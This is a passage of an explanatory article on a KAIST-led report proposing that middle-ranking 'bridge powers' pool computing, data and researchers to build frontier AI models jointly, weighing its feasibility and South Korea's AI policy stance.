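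### A proposal for joint AI development

KAIST's Global Center for Development and Strategy, which helped organise the summit, also published a report on South Korea's place in the AI race with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, the Canadian institute Mila and the Paris Peace Forum. KAIST announced the report in December 2025 in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). Kim is on the centre's staff list, but Kyung Ryul Park led the KAIST team and the university's announcements don't mention Kim in connection with the report, so it is not evidence of her views.

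The proposal concerns "bridge powers", countries that have real AI capacity but cannot match the United States or China on their own, such as South Korea, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany and Singapore. The report estimates that the United States has 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15% (KAIST, 2026). A bridge power that cannot build its own frontier models will depend on foreign companies for them and have little influence over how they work. The report therefore recommends that these countries pool computing power, data and researchers to develop frontier models together. Its precedents for such collaboration are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory; ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France; and the aircraft maker Airbus.

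On those figures, all the countries outside the two leaders share the remaining 10%, less than a seventh of the American total. The plan could still work, since American capacity is split among rival companies and much of it serves existing customers. The harder problem is political, because each government would have to pay for a model it doesn't control. The partners would also compete to sell products based on that model, whereas CERN's members can share discoveries about particles without losing sales to each other. And the partners would have to agree quickly, because a late AI model would face cheaper and better ones. ITER is many years behind schedule, but a fusion reactor may still be worth having when it comes late.

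South Korea would be a difficult partner to recruit because it wants to be one of the top three AI powers and is investing heavily to own every layer of the technology, according to a column in Herald Business. Ha Jung-woo, vice chairman of the presidential council on AI strategy, said in August 2026 that the country must keep building its own capabilities. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports his warning that controls on frontier models could return at any time, after the United States restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. A shared model would offer some protection against that, though the partners would probably still need American chips to train it. Ha also wants a review of whether the national model project can narrow the gap with the leaders. If it can't, Seoul will have a stronger reason to consider a joint model.
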